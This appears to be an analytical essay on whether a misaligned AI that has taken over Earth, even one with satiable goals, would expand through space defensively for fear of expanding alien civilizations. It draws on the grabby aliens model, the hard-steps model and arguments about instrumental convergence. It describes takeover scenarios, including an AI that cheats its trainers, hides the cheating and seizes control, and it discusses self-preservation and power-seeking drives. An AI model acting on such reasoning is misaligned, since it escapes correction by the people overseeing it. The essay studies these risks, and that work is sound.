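# Would the prospect of meeting expanding alien civilizations push a satisfied AI towards expansionist goals?

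## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked what an AI would do if it took control of Earth from humanity. A separate literature, mostly by astronomers, physicists and economists, covers whether other civilizations are spreading through space and how soon they might arrive. The question here combines these topics, and few writers have asked it in full. Suppose an AI that controls Earth wants only a limited amount of resources. Would the prospect of meeting expanding alien civilizations still lead it to expand, and would competition with them favour AI systems that want expansion for its own sake?

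Nobody has seen an AI take over a planet or found an alien civilization, so the evidence consists of arguments, mathematical models and comparisons with competition among people and animals. The people who offer this evidence usually consider only AI or only alien civilizations.

### An AI that has already won

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In this scenario, a misaligned AI has taken over, and no government, army or other AI system on Earth can overrule it, switch it off or compete with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an agent in this position a "singleton". The AI's technology is also far more advanced than human technology, so it can travel between stars.

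An AI with modest wants could still try to seize power. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compares such wants to human hunger, which costs little to satisfy but would lead almost anyone to lie, cheat or steal if there were no other way to eat. It also retells a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a powerful AI nicknamed Alex wants things like high scores and its trainers' approval. When the trainers catch it cheating and penalise it, it learns to cheat without getting caught, and it eventually seizes control to secure its rewards. Redwood Research proposes giving AI systems the things they want that cost little to provide, but does not expect this to keep working once an AI is vastly stronger than humanity.

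Fear of interference is another motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out that people could build a second superintelligence, which might compete with the first for whatever it holds. They also warn that an AI with modest wants would still not be safe to live beside. Even if it wanted only a few solar systems' worth of material, it would start on Earth, and the simplest way to begin would leave the planet uninhabitable.

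### Goals that fill up and goals that do not

A satiable goal is one that limited resources can satisfy fully or almost fully. An AI that wants to run one star system as it likes has a satiable goal, because once it controls the star, the planets and enough machinery to arrange them, a second star adds little or nothing. An insatiable goal is one for which more resources always help appreciably. The standard example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, since every new galaxy contains more metal.

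The research organisation Forethought, in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), proposes training AI systems to avoid large gambles, and the formula it recommends also makes a good definition of a satiable goal. If *w* is an agent's wealth in dollars, its satisfaction is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how quickly its wants fill up. With α at 0.01, $394 already buys about 98 per cent of the satisfaction that any fortune could buy. Forethought contrasts this agent with one that values paperclips in strict proportion to their number, for which half the universe is worth exactly half as much as the whole.

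Diminishing returns alone do not make a goal satiable. If every doubling of resources added the same amount of satisfaction, each extra star would add less than the one before, but the total would grow without limit. An AI with that goal would therefore still gain from a second galaxy.

The term also has to cover all of an AI's wants taken together. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not stockpile canisters of it. If someone with enough air also wants to keep making the world better, a want that can never be fully satisfied, their combined wants are insatiable.

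An AI with an expansionist goal values spreading or gaining resources for its own sake, so it would expand even if doing so served no other goal. The paperclip maker, by contrast, takes galaxies because they contain metal, and would stay at home if it found a way to make more paperclips there.

### Why a satisfied AI might stop, and why neighbours matter

An AI that already has what it wants gains almost nothing from another star. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) lists reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. It may foresee no use for the technology, expect the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits, or hold a value that requires it to abstain. It may also doubt its own stability, and so avoid anything that could turn part of itself against the rest. These reasons concern technology in general, but they all apply to settling other stars too.

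The resources needed for expansion deter a satisfied AI less than one might expect. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination, so its owner needs only one successful launch. Bostrom imagines an AI whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that they met the specification. It would never stop gathering resources as long as doing so sacrificed nothing that mattered to it and no other action had a greater expected benefit. On Bostrom's account, impatience would not stop it either. An AI that cares little about the distant future discounts the gains from a probe launched 100 million years from now, but it discounts the resources used for the launch by the same factor. A satisfied AI therefore stays at home only if even an expansion that takes few resources would sacrifice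 or risk more than the small remaining gain in satisfaction is worth.

Rivals would give a satisfied AI something larger to gain from expanding. Bostrom remarks that some present-day reasons for developing technology, such as arms races, would not apply to a singleton, because it has no rivals. It is a short inference from this that expecting to meet aliens would restart the race. Yudkowsky and Soares state this conclusion directly on the If Anyone Builds It page. They say that if there is even one thing an AI wants to defend until the end of time, it will prefer to spend the universe's resources on gathering matter and building defences, in case distant aliens arrive millions of years later. Defensive expansion means taking territory to protect what one already has, rather than to use the territory.

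The possibility of aliens can matter to an AI even if none exist. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) considers an AI that cannot rule them out. Its main example is the "grabby aliens" model of the economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors, in which some civilizations expand rapidly through space. The essay concludes that an AI that expected to meet aliens might show restraint by keeping humanity alive, at little sacrifice to itself, so as to look trustworthy to them. A satisfied AI with possible neighbours has something to prepare for, and taking more territory is one of several ways to prepare.

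### A claim about behaviour and a claim about goals

The question covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The behaviour claim is that a satiable AI would expand for defence without changing its goals. The goals claim is that competition leaves more and more resources with lineages that want expansion for its own sake. A lineage is a line of AI systems, copied or built from one another, that hands down its goals.

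Neither claim requires the AI to change its goals. An AI has a strong reason to keep its goals, because a future version of itself with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. There are exceptions. For example, an agent whose goals others can inspect might adopt a new one to make a promise believable. But the goals claim rests on expansionist goals gaining a larger share relative to other goals, which can happen without any AI changing its own.

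Two invented cases show that either claim can be true without the other. In the first, ten civilizations are each run by one AI and each hold one star system. Nine of the AIs are satiable and judge that a small, well-guarded home is safest, so they stay put. The tenth wants to spread. By the time it holds a million systems, an AI with expansionist goals controls more than 99.99 per cent of occupied systems, although no AI has changed anything about itself. The goals claim is true in this case and the behaviour claim is false.

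Now suppose all ten AIs are satiable and nervous. Each sends out probes at the same speed until the territories touch, builds the probes so that they cannot depart from the original goal, and leaves most of the stars it captures alone except for a garrison. All ten have expanded, so the behaviour claim is true. AIs with expansionist goals hold no territory and have no way to gain any, so the goals claim is false.

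The claims also depend on different facts. The behaviour claim requires only that the AI thinks rivals may exist. The goals claim requires lineages that actually differ in how much they want to expand, whether in separate civilizations or among the AI's own descendants. Descendants could diverge because distance makes supervision slow. A message from Earth to the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to arrive, and the reply takes just as long.

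### What hangs on the answer

If a satisfied AI stays at home, the galaxies its probes could have reached stay untouched unless somebody else takes them. The opening post of *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* uses the name "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" for the idea that space-faring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity founds one. The hypothesis is about humanity, but it applies in the same way to an AI from Earth. If it is true, the AI's choice determines who holds the galaxies nearest to Earth but hardly affects how much of the universe goes unused. If it is false, an AI that stays at home could leave an enormous region permanently empty, while one that expands defensively could fill that region with little besides fortifications.

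The other stake is how long the winners of a takeover stay in power. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises the possibility that star systems are strongly defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Whoever holds the star systems at the start could then, in principle, keep them indefinitely. This would make lock-in, the fixing of a civilization's goals so that competition can no longer change them, a realistic prospect. The goals that guide a civilization in the first years after a takeover might still guide it a billion years later.

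*Until the stars burn out* cautions that, over such time spans, a chance of failure too small to notice in a human lifetime adds up. For illustration, if an arrangement has the same chance *k* of ending in any given year, it lasts 1/*k* years on average, so a yearly chance of one in a million gives it about a million years. To have even odds of surviving for a billion years, it needs a yearly chance of failure no higher than about seven in ten billion. Pressure from expansionist lineages could raise *k*, so the goals claim matters even to an AI that has locked in its goals with great care.

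### The four views and the points in dispute

On one view, a satisfied AI would still spread through space, because wider territory makes its home safer. On another, it would stay small, hide or share space with its neighbours. The case for hiding draws on the dark forest hypothesis, which holds that a civilization invites attack by revealing itself. The economist Wim Naudé uses this hypothesis in an argument about existential risk. Some writers think that competition rewards expansionist goals, so that lineages which care about little besides spreading come to hold most of the resources. Their critics answer that AI systems with many other goals can compete almost as well by expanding first and pursuing what they value afterwards.

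Much of the disagreement is about which goals are truly satiable and whether AI systems would have them. Writers also disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage over interstellar distances. It is also unsettled whether an AI that expanded to keep rivals away would create new rivals within its own ranks.

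## When an AI from Earth would meet other civilizations

An AI from Earth has some reason to expect no expanding rivals from within the Milky Way. Self-replicating probes could have crossed the galaxy many times over since it formed, yet Earth stayed undisturbed long enough for people to evolve. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 took this as evidence that nobody in the galaxy had ever launched such probes. If they were right, any expanding rivals started in other galaxies, so an estimate of when they might arrive has to cover the whole universe.

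The best-known estimate comes from the grabby aliens model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). In this model, a grabby civilization expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds and keeps that space until another grabby civilization displaces it. A civilization is quiet if it does not expand fast, does not last long or makes no visible changes, so a satisfied AI that stayed at home would count as quiet. The model has only three adjustable numbers: how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilization rises as the universe ages, how often such civilizations appear overall, and how fast they expand.

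### Hard steps

The steepness comes from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Life on a planet has to pass through a series of steps before anyone can build a spacecraft. Possible steps include the origin of life, the first cells with a nucleus and the evolution of human intelligence. A step is hard if the average wait for it is far longer than the planet stays habitable.

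If the average wait for one hard step is *a*, the chance that it happens within a much shorter time *T* is about *T*/*a*. For *n* hard steps that must happen in order, the chance is about

T^n / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

so it grows as *T* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Easy steps only use up some of the time, and steps that a planet can try only once lower the chance without altering how it grows.

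Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically turns cancerous only after six or seven mutations, each unlikely within a lifetime. Almost no cell gets that far, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, so about 40 per cent of people develop cancer. In Carter's model, planets are like cells in that nearly all of them fail, but there are so many that a few succeed.

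Among planets that finish every hard step in time, each step takes the same time on average, however difficult it was, and the time left over at the end has that same average. With *n* hard steps in a habitable period *T*, the average is *T*/(*n* + 1). Hanson and colleagues put Earth's habitable period at about 5.4 billion years, of which complex life has about 1.1 billion left, which implies about four hard steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value and treat three to twelve as plausible. The estimate is loose because it comes from two durations on a single planet, and geologists' figures for the wait before first life differ by a factor of four.

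A similar law holds roughly for a whole galaxy, where stars form at different times and their planets last for different lengths of time. In the model, therefore, the chance that each galaxy-sized region has produced a grabby civilization by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*.

### Why humanity looks early

About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will shine roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around these small, dim stars can support life, most of the time available for life is still to come. Long-lived planets have an even greater advantage if civilizations arise only after several very unlikely evolutionary steps, known as hard steps. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times the chance of producing a civilization. Almost all civilizations should then appear in the distant future, and humanity, 13.8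 billion years after the Big Bang, looks very early.

Hanson and colleagues used estimates of when stars form and how long they last to calculate how early humanity appeared compared with other civilizations. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1 per cent of civilizations for any number of hard steps they consider plausible. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity is in about the earliest tenth with six hard steps.

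They explain this by supposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and that no new civilization can arise inside their territory. The civilizations that would have appeared on long-lived planets trillions of years from now then never do, because those planets are already taken. Humanity's date is ordinary among the civilizations that do appear.

A simpler explanation is that planets around small stars cannot support advanced life, because they tend to keep one side permanently facing the star, suffer violent flares and lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's. Most of these problems would matter little on ocean worlds, for example, which make up a large share of planets. A deadline, by contrast, applies to every kind of life.

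### Estimating the rate and the speed

Hanson and colleagues estimate how often grabby civilizations appear by treating humanity's current date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This method doesn't require humanity to ever become one. They compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging that you could jump 1.3 metres there, compared with half a metre on Earth. You would learn that the planet's gravity is weak even if you never jumped.

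The simulation scatters 100 million starting points at random through space, with later dates more likely according to the power law. It then deletes every starting point that an earlier civilization would already have reached. Changing the expansion speed only rescales the distances in the remaining pattern, and changing the rate at which civilizations appear only rescales the times. One set of runs therefore covers every speed and rate for a given power, and humanity's date fixes the scale in years.

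The estimate of fast expansion rests on the absence of visible aliens. In the simulations, grabby civilizations hold a third to a half of the universe's volume at a typical starting date, and their territories should look far larger than the full Moon in the sky. Astronomers see no such territories. Fast expansion explains this more easily than slow expansion because the front arrives soon after its own light. If we could see the aliens, they would probably have reached Earth already, and people would never have evolved.

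The physicist S. Jay Olson modelled expanding civilizations before Hanson did. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), his formula for the expected number of visible civilizations contains the factor 1 − v³, where *v* is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The factor falls from 0.875 at half the speed of light to 0.27 at 90 per cent and 0.03 at 99 per cent. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson 2018) had pointed out that astronomers might see no civilization beyond the Milky Way even if expanding life had filled a substantial fraction of the universe. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with the fact that we see no alien civilizations, and they conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

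This inference fails if the aliens' territory looks much like empty space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes this point about automated industry that could spread without obvious signs. On that account, the grabby aliens model still limits how many expanding civilizations there can be, but an empty sky is weak evidence about whether an expansion front is advancing. Civilizations that hope to coexist with others might also choose to leave few traces. Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate of speed would not hold if the territory were this hard to see, and they suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky.

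### When contact would come

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that each will eventually control about 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants became grabby soon, they would meet another such civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Two of the paper's scenarios show that the date varies widely even when the speed and the power are known.

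| Chance that the first meeting comes sooner | Half the speed of light, power 6 | Three quarters of the speed of light, power 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 1 in 4 | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 3 in 4 | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

The longest estimated waits before a meeting are the least reliable, because they arise when humanity is among the earliest grabby civilizations. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the power law fits the more realistic calculation worst in that case.

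All these dates assume that both sides expand. If the AI stays at home, the other civilization's front has to cover the whole distance alone, so the wait is twice as long in the model's own units of time, which correct for the growth of space. Under the model's approximate rule for converting those units into years, a wait of 200 million to 2 billion years, for example, becomes about 400 million to 4 billion. But a satisfied AI that stayed at home would hold far less when the other civilization arrived than one that had expanded.

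The model can also be used to estimate how many quiet neighbours there might be. Suppose one civilization in *R* becomes grabby and the rest stay quiet. With a power of six, Hanson and colleagues find that *R* must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in the Milky Way. For us to expect one that is active now, *R* must exceed ten million, if quiet civilizations last a million years on average. A satisfied AI that stayed at home could last far longer than that, so the lower threshold matters more for such AIs. Few of them are likely to share the galaxy with an AI from Earth unless expansion is very rare.

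### The reachable universe

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving now to reach. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a craft leaving now could ever reach. To find its size, let *a(t)* be the factor by which distances between galaxies have grown. A front moving at speed *u* past nearby galaxies covers, on a map that stretches along with space, the distance

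∫ u / a(t) dt

As *a(t)* grows faster and faster, each additional billion years adds less to this sum, and the total approaches a limit. Light leaving Earth now could reach galaxies that are currently up to about 16.5 billion light-years away, a region with about 4.5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe. The maximum distance is proportional to speed, so a front moving at half the speed of light could reach an eighth of that region's volume.

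In Hanson and colleagues' central estimates this limit hardly matters, because a civilization meets its rivals' borders long before the growth of space would stop it. They count nearly 40 billion galaxies within reach at the speed of light and nearly 5 billion at half that speed. The largest territory they predict, 30 million galaxies, is less than 1 per cent of the smaller figure.

The limit matters a great deal if expanding civilizations are rarer than estimated. Suppose an AI stays at home, and the average number of rivals whose fronts could ever reach it is 0.1. If rivals are scattered at random, the chance of contact is about 10 per cent. If the AI instead expands at the same speed as its rivals and starts at the same time, it can meet civilizations that began up to twice as far away. That region has eight times the volume, so the average rises to 0.8 and the chance of contact to about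 55 per cent. The starting figure of 0.1 is illustrative, but the factor of eight doesn't depend on it. In a sparsely populated universe, most of the rivals an expanding AI met could never have reached its home.

### Objections to the argument from earliness

The case for a deadline depends on hard steps, and some researchers doubt that there are any. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose a model without them in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Under such a model, extra time would raise a planet's chances less steeply, and humanity's date would need much less explanation. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* describes two such alternatives. Complexity might need a long but predictable chain of innovations, or the planet's environment might take billions of years to become suitable. The paper still presents the hard-steps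 model as attractive, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of why people see no other intelligent life. That absence would be harder to explain if complex life reliably arose wherever a planet lasted long enough.

Even with hard steps, the power law describes how the chance of a civilization grows over time but doesn't determine how large that chance is. The average wait for a single step could be longer than the entire time the universe can support life, in which case humanity may well be alone in its reachable universe. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) uses a new method for reasoning about our place among possible observers and concludes that the early appearance of life on Earth does not rule this out. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of civilizations from the shape of the curve by assuming that humanity's date is a typical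 starting date for a grabby civilization. An AI that rejected this assumption could accept their whole account of hard steps and still expect no neighbours.

The grabby aliens argument also has the same form as the Doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of births to predict when humanity will end. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If humanity dies out soon, it is unsurprising to be one of the first 200 billion. If 200 trillion people will eventually live, only one in a thousand will be so early. The conclusion is that humanity will probably die out soon, which most people find hard to accept. Similarly, humanity's early date is more likely if grabby civilizations will prevent all later ones from arising.

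Such an update also depends on how probable each hypothesis was to begin with. Setting those starting probabilities would require knowing the physics of the universe and the history of its stars without knowing that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang beside a star like the Sun, and nobody has been in that position. If the grabby scenario starts out many orders of magnitude less likely than its rivals, the fact that we are early does not make it probable.

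A parallel argument supports the opposite conclusion. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, they may contain vastly more observers than have ever lived outside them, and nearly all of those observers will live later than people do now. Living this early and outside any grabby civilization would then be strong evidence against the scenario. Hanson and colleagues avoid this conclusion by comparing humanity only with other civilizations at their starting dates.

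The method of Brewer and colleagues helps show how the two arguments differ. It supports hypotheses according to the proportion of all observers who share one's situation. In their example, a woman's birth in Wales is evidence about the proportion of people who are Welsh, but not directly about how many people there are. If we extend the example to aliens, the proportion is the product of two shares: the share of all observers who live outside grabby civilizations, and the share of those outsiders who appear as early as humanity. The grabby scenario raises the second share but may enormously lower the first. The size of that drop depends on whether grabby civilizations contain many observers. If most expansion consists of machines that leave captured galaxies nearly empty, the parallel argument becomes much weaker.

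Another criticism is that the scenario depends on at least five assumptions, each of which makes it less likely. The civilizations must expand fast, last indefinitely, change their space visibly, prevent new civilizations from arising there, and appear according to a power law. If each assumption had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, all five would hold only about 17 per cent of the time. The criticism matters less for an AI worried about contact, which needs to know only whether some civilization within range expands fast and lasts long enough to arrive. An invisible civilization, or one that let others arise in its territory, could still reach the AI.

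Even those two assumptions may be wrong. Nobody has shown that travel between galaxies is possible, and civilizations able to attempt it may destroy themselves first. Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) answers some of the doubts about motive, but only for civilizations that have already filled their own galaxy. Such civilizations have the technology and have shown that they want to spread. With self-replicating craft, even a mild preference for further expansion in any one of 100 billion solar systems would be enough for the expansion to continue.

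### An estimate without hard steps

The astronomer David Kipping thinks that models like Hanson's have too many assumptions, any one of which a critic can use to dismiss the whole. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, therefore drops the power law. Galaxies launch self-spreading machines at a constant average rate λ, the machines spread at a fixed speed, and none start before a chosen date. The fraction of the universe they have filled by now is

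f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where *k* depends on the speed and the starting date.

Machines could fill the universe even if very few galaxies ever launched any. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could first start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, launches from one galaxy in a million would be enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many launches would raise the filled fraction from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Most possible launch rates therefore leave the universe almost empty or almost full, and only a narrow range leaves it partly full, as in the grabby aliens model.

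Which of these we should expect depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should regard ourselves as random members of some group of observers who actually exist. Kipping notes that this gives little guidance if we know only that we live in an unfilled region, because even a nearly full universe would have some gaps, and anyone like us would have to live in one. The self-indication assumption instead favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If civilizations appear in proportion to λ but only in unfilled space, their number is proportional to λ × e^(−kλ), which is highest when the universe is about 63 per cent full. On this assumption, an AI from Earth should expect to meet other civilizations fairly soon by cosmic standards.

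The main weakness of self-indication, which Brewer and colleagues discuss, is that it strongly favours crowded universes simply because they contain more chances for someone like us to exist. The conclusions of self-sampling seem to depend on which group of observers one chooses. Self-sampling can also explain humanity's early date without any aliens, provided that planets around small stars are mostly barren. Anyone confident that those planets can support advanced life has more reason to expect a deadline.

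Kipping warns against extending his model far into the future because it leaves out the decline of star formation and the death of stars, so it gives no date for a meeting. But it shows that an AI could reasonably take expanding aliens seriously without accepting hard steps.

### What an AI could infer

An AI that took over Earth tomorrow could not be certain whether it would meet another civilization. If the expected number of rivals within range is *N*, and they are scattered at random, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−N). But *N* could be almost anything. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to *N* being 0.001, 1 and 1,000. The average is over 300 rivals, but the chance of meeting any is only about 54 per cent, because there is a one-in-three chance that *N* is 0.001 and almost no rivals are within range. Better calculation alone would not remove this uncertainty, which comes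 from ignorance about how easily life and intelligence arise.

Observation could reduce this uncertainty. The clearest evidence would be a visible expansion front, though a fast one would give relatively little warning. Ignoring the growth of space, a front that starts a billion light-years away and moves at half the speed of light arrives a billion years after the first light from it. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it arrives only about 10 million years after. An AI with much larger telescopes could also search for faint borders of the kind Hanson and colleagues describe, which would be strong evidence too. If it found nothing, slow or quiet expansion nearby would become less likely, but expansion at nearly the speed of light would remain possible.

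Evidence that planets around small stars can support complex life would strengthen the case for the deadline, because it would make humanity's early date harder to explain. Brewer and colleagues suggest that life around such stars may be uncommon but could continue far into the future. In that case, humanity's early date would be less puzzling but would still need explaining.

The AI could also learn from its own case. If it found that it could build probes that travel between galaxies, it could rule out the impossibility of such travel as an explanation for an empty sky. If it had taken control of its planet and wanted little else, it would know that at least one AI that took over its planet was satiable. To adapt the Welsh example, suppose the AI begins by treating every proportion of satiable AIs among those that take over planets, from none to all, as equally likely. After counting itself,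 it should raise the probability that most of them are satiable from one half to three quarters.

In Hanson and colleagues' model, however, learning that most AIs are easily satisfied would give a satisfied AI little comfort. They estimate the number of grabby civilizations from the date at which humanity appeared, and assume that this number does not depend on the ratio of quiet civilizations to grabby ones. Learning this would therefore raise the estimated number of quiet civilizations without lowering the estimated number of grabby ones.

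## The view that a satisfied AI would expand to protect itself

An AI that cannot rule out expanding alien rivals has to decide what to do about them before they arrive. Some writers think even a satisfied AI would start expanding straight away.

According to this argument, an AI that has reached its goal may still need to expand to keep what it has. Suppose an AI has arranged its one star system to its liking and wants to keep it that way for as long as possible. A civilization expanding from another galaxy could still take the system, and more territory would help the AI resist. Distant outposts would give earlier warning, an attacker would have more space to cross, and extra stars and planets would supply energy and material for defences. The AI has no better use for the resources that expansion would take, and it cannot wait indefinitely, since other civilizations may take any region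 it leaves empty.

On the If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to an AI that only wants to paint one particular car red. Such an AI could still spend energy on making extra sure the car was red, and on defences to stop anyone ever painting it blue. They add that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is to have at least one it can never fully satisfy.

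The argument is weaker if the AI's goal has a time limit. An AI that wanted to keep its star system for a million years and did not care what happened afterwards would have little to fear from aliens, because a meeting that soon is very unlikely under Hanson and colleagues' model.

The argument is also weaker if the AI is impatient, because it would spend resources on expansion long before it gained any protection. Suppose an AI values each year one hundred-millionth less than the year before. This would make almost no difference over a human lifetime, but the AI would give an event 500 million years away less than 1 per cent of its full weight. However, Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that a very long-lived civilization would plan far ahead, and might treat a risk a million years away much as people treat one a century away.

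### Protection as a means to other ends

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Because of this idea, writers expect a satisfied AI to want security even if nobody designed it to.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described such goals as "drives" in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007). His later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates them with a robot that only wants to win chess games against good players. The robot cannot win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from doing so. Because damage usually happens in one place, the robot also has a reason to store its data in several places and to spread copies of itself through space. Omohundro derives space exploration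 separately, from the drive to gather resources, because most resources are in space and whoever gets to a region first can prevent others from using it.

Bostrom's list of convergent goals, in his 2012 paper and later book, includes self-preservation and keeping one's present goals as well as acquiring resources. A satisfied AI has little direct use for more resources, but it still has reason to preserve itself. Spreading copies of itself would help with that, even if it had no interest in the stars those copies occupied. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, describes an AI that only wants to keep a single button pressed. That AI has reason to protect the button for as long as it wants it pressed.

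*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models these arguments mathematically. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent chooses what to do in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's satisfaction is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that needs resources at the start but eventually recovers them, such as building solar panels.

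The main theorem concerns a region whose state does not matter to the agent. Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve without taking anything from that region. If a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a result better than *u*, every optimal plan exploits the region. A satisfied agent does not meet this condition, because *u* is already as high as its goal allows. A weaker theorem still applies. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's optimal plans, at least one optimal plan exploits the region. A satisfied agent would do equally well by leaving the region alone, so the model does not determine which it would choose.

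A possible invader would break this tie. If extra resources make the agent less likely to lose what it has, then without them it can expect less than full satisfaction at best, and the condition of the main theorem seems to hold again. This is an inference from the model, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares did not design for conflict. They acknowledge that it can handle other agents only if the agent can somehow predict what will happen in the regions those agents occupy. The model can represent self-preservation crudely, for example by having the agent lose all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states, and alien conquest could be one such state.

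In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any AI that needs to exist for a long time, even one without unlimited ambitions, has reason to build the means to defeat its actual and possible rivals. Their list of enemies includes the AI's creators, national governments, other research teams, other AI systems and "hypothetical enemies", such as a rival AI that might appear later or an alien AI in space. An AI that has already taken over Earth has dealt with most of these, but not the hypothetical enemies.

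They also argue that even a mind that does not try to maximize anything must temporarily adopt military goals or lose to rivals that do. They compare this to civilians putting on uniforms in wartime. The comparison suits a struggle between AI systems on Earth better than a possible threat from another galaxy, because an AI on Earth would know its rivals existed.

These arguments give a satisfied AI a reason to want security, but territory is only one way to get it. Lane starts from the same two drives, self-preservation and acquiring resources, and predicts that advanced civilizations would not colonize widely. Lane thinks they could meet their material needs around their home star and would seek safety by hiding and removing threats. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may not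 predict much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, a hidden base and a thousand visible star systems may be impossible to rank, since each would be the stronger position against a different kind of enemy. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is more critical of attempts to prove that AI systems would seek power, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems.

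### What territory has to be worth

A satisfied AI deciding whether to expand has to compare the protection it would gain with what it would give up or put at risk. It should expand if

q × (L₀ − Lₓ) > c + r

where *q* is the chance that a hostile expander arrives. L₀ is the chance that the AI then loses what it values if it stayed at home, and Lₓ is the same chance if it holds territory. The cost *c* is the share of its goal that the AI gives up by spending resources on expansion. The risk *r* is the chance that expansion itself destroys what the AI wants to protect. All the terms are fractions of the goal's full value, and simply adding them works well when the risks are small.

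Suppose that *q* is 1 per cent, L₀ is 0.4 and Lₓ is 0.1. Territory then saves the AI 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003 of the value of its goal. If *c* is close to zero and *r* is 0.001, the AI should expand. If *r* is 0.01, it should stay at home, although the aliens are just as dangerous and the territory is just as useful. At that risk, expansion would make sense only if *q* exceeded about 3.3 per cent.

The strongest part of the case is that *c* can be tiny. Under the formula for satisfaction from Forethought's work on risk-averse AIs, with α at 0.01, an agent with $2,000 that spends half of it on defence loses about 0.00005 in satisfaction. The gain of 0.003 is more than sixty times larger. A paperclip maker that spent the same share would lose half of what it wanted, so in this respect a satisfied AI gives up less for defence than a greedy one.

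Expansion would be harder to justify for an AI that wanted other regions left alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their main theorem to an agent that cares somewhat about the region it might exploit. The gain elsewhere must then exceed the largest difference that the region's state could make to the agent. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests using this kind of preference as a safety measure. Developers could give an AI an active desire not to colonize space, to try to override its instrumental reasons for doing so. They might remove the desire later if they succeeded in making the AI corrigible, meaning that it accepted correction. Such a desire raises *c* in the inequality, perhaps far above anything that protection could be worth.

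Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also has no counterpart to *r*. They treat extra resources as harmless because more resources only add to what an agent can do. But the descendants of an AI's probes might turn against it. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has reason to fear more capable systems, even those that result from its own self-improvement. If so, a cautious AI might not trust the fleets it would need for defence.

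The value of L₀ − Lₓ depends on how the AI could lose. Suppose it needs only one copy of itself to survive somewhere, and each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction. With three copies, the chance of losing them all is one in a thousand. Copies protect well against accidents such as an exploding star, but much less well against an expansion front that moves through one system after another, because whatever defeats the first copy will probably defeat the others. Copies are also useless to an AI that cares about one particular car. For that AI, territory helps only if it keeps attackers away from the car or supplies the defences around it.

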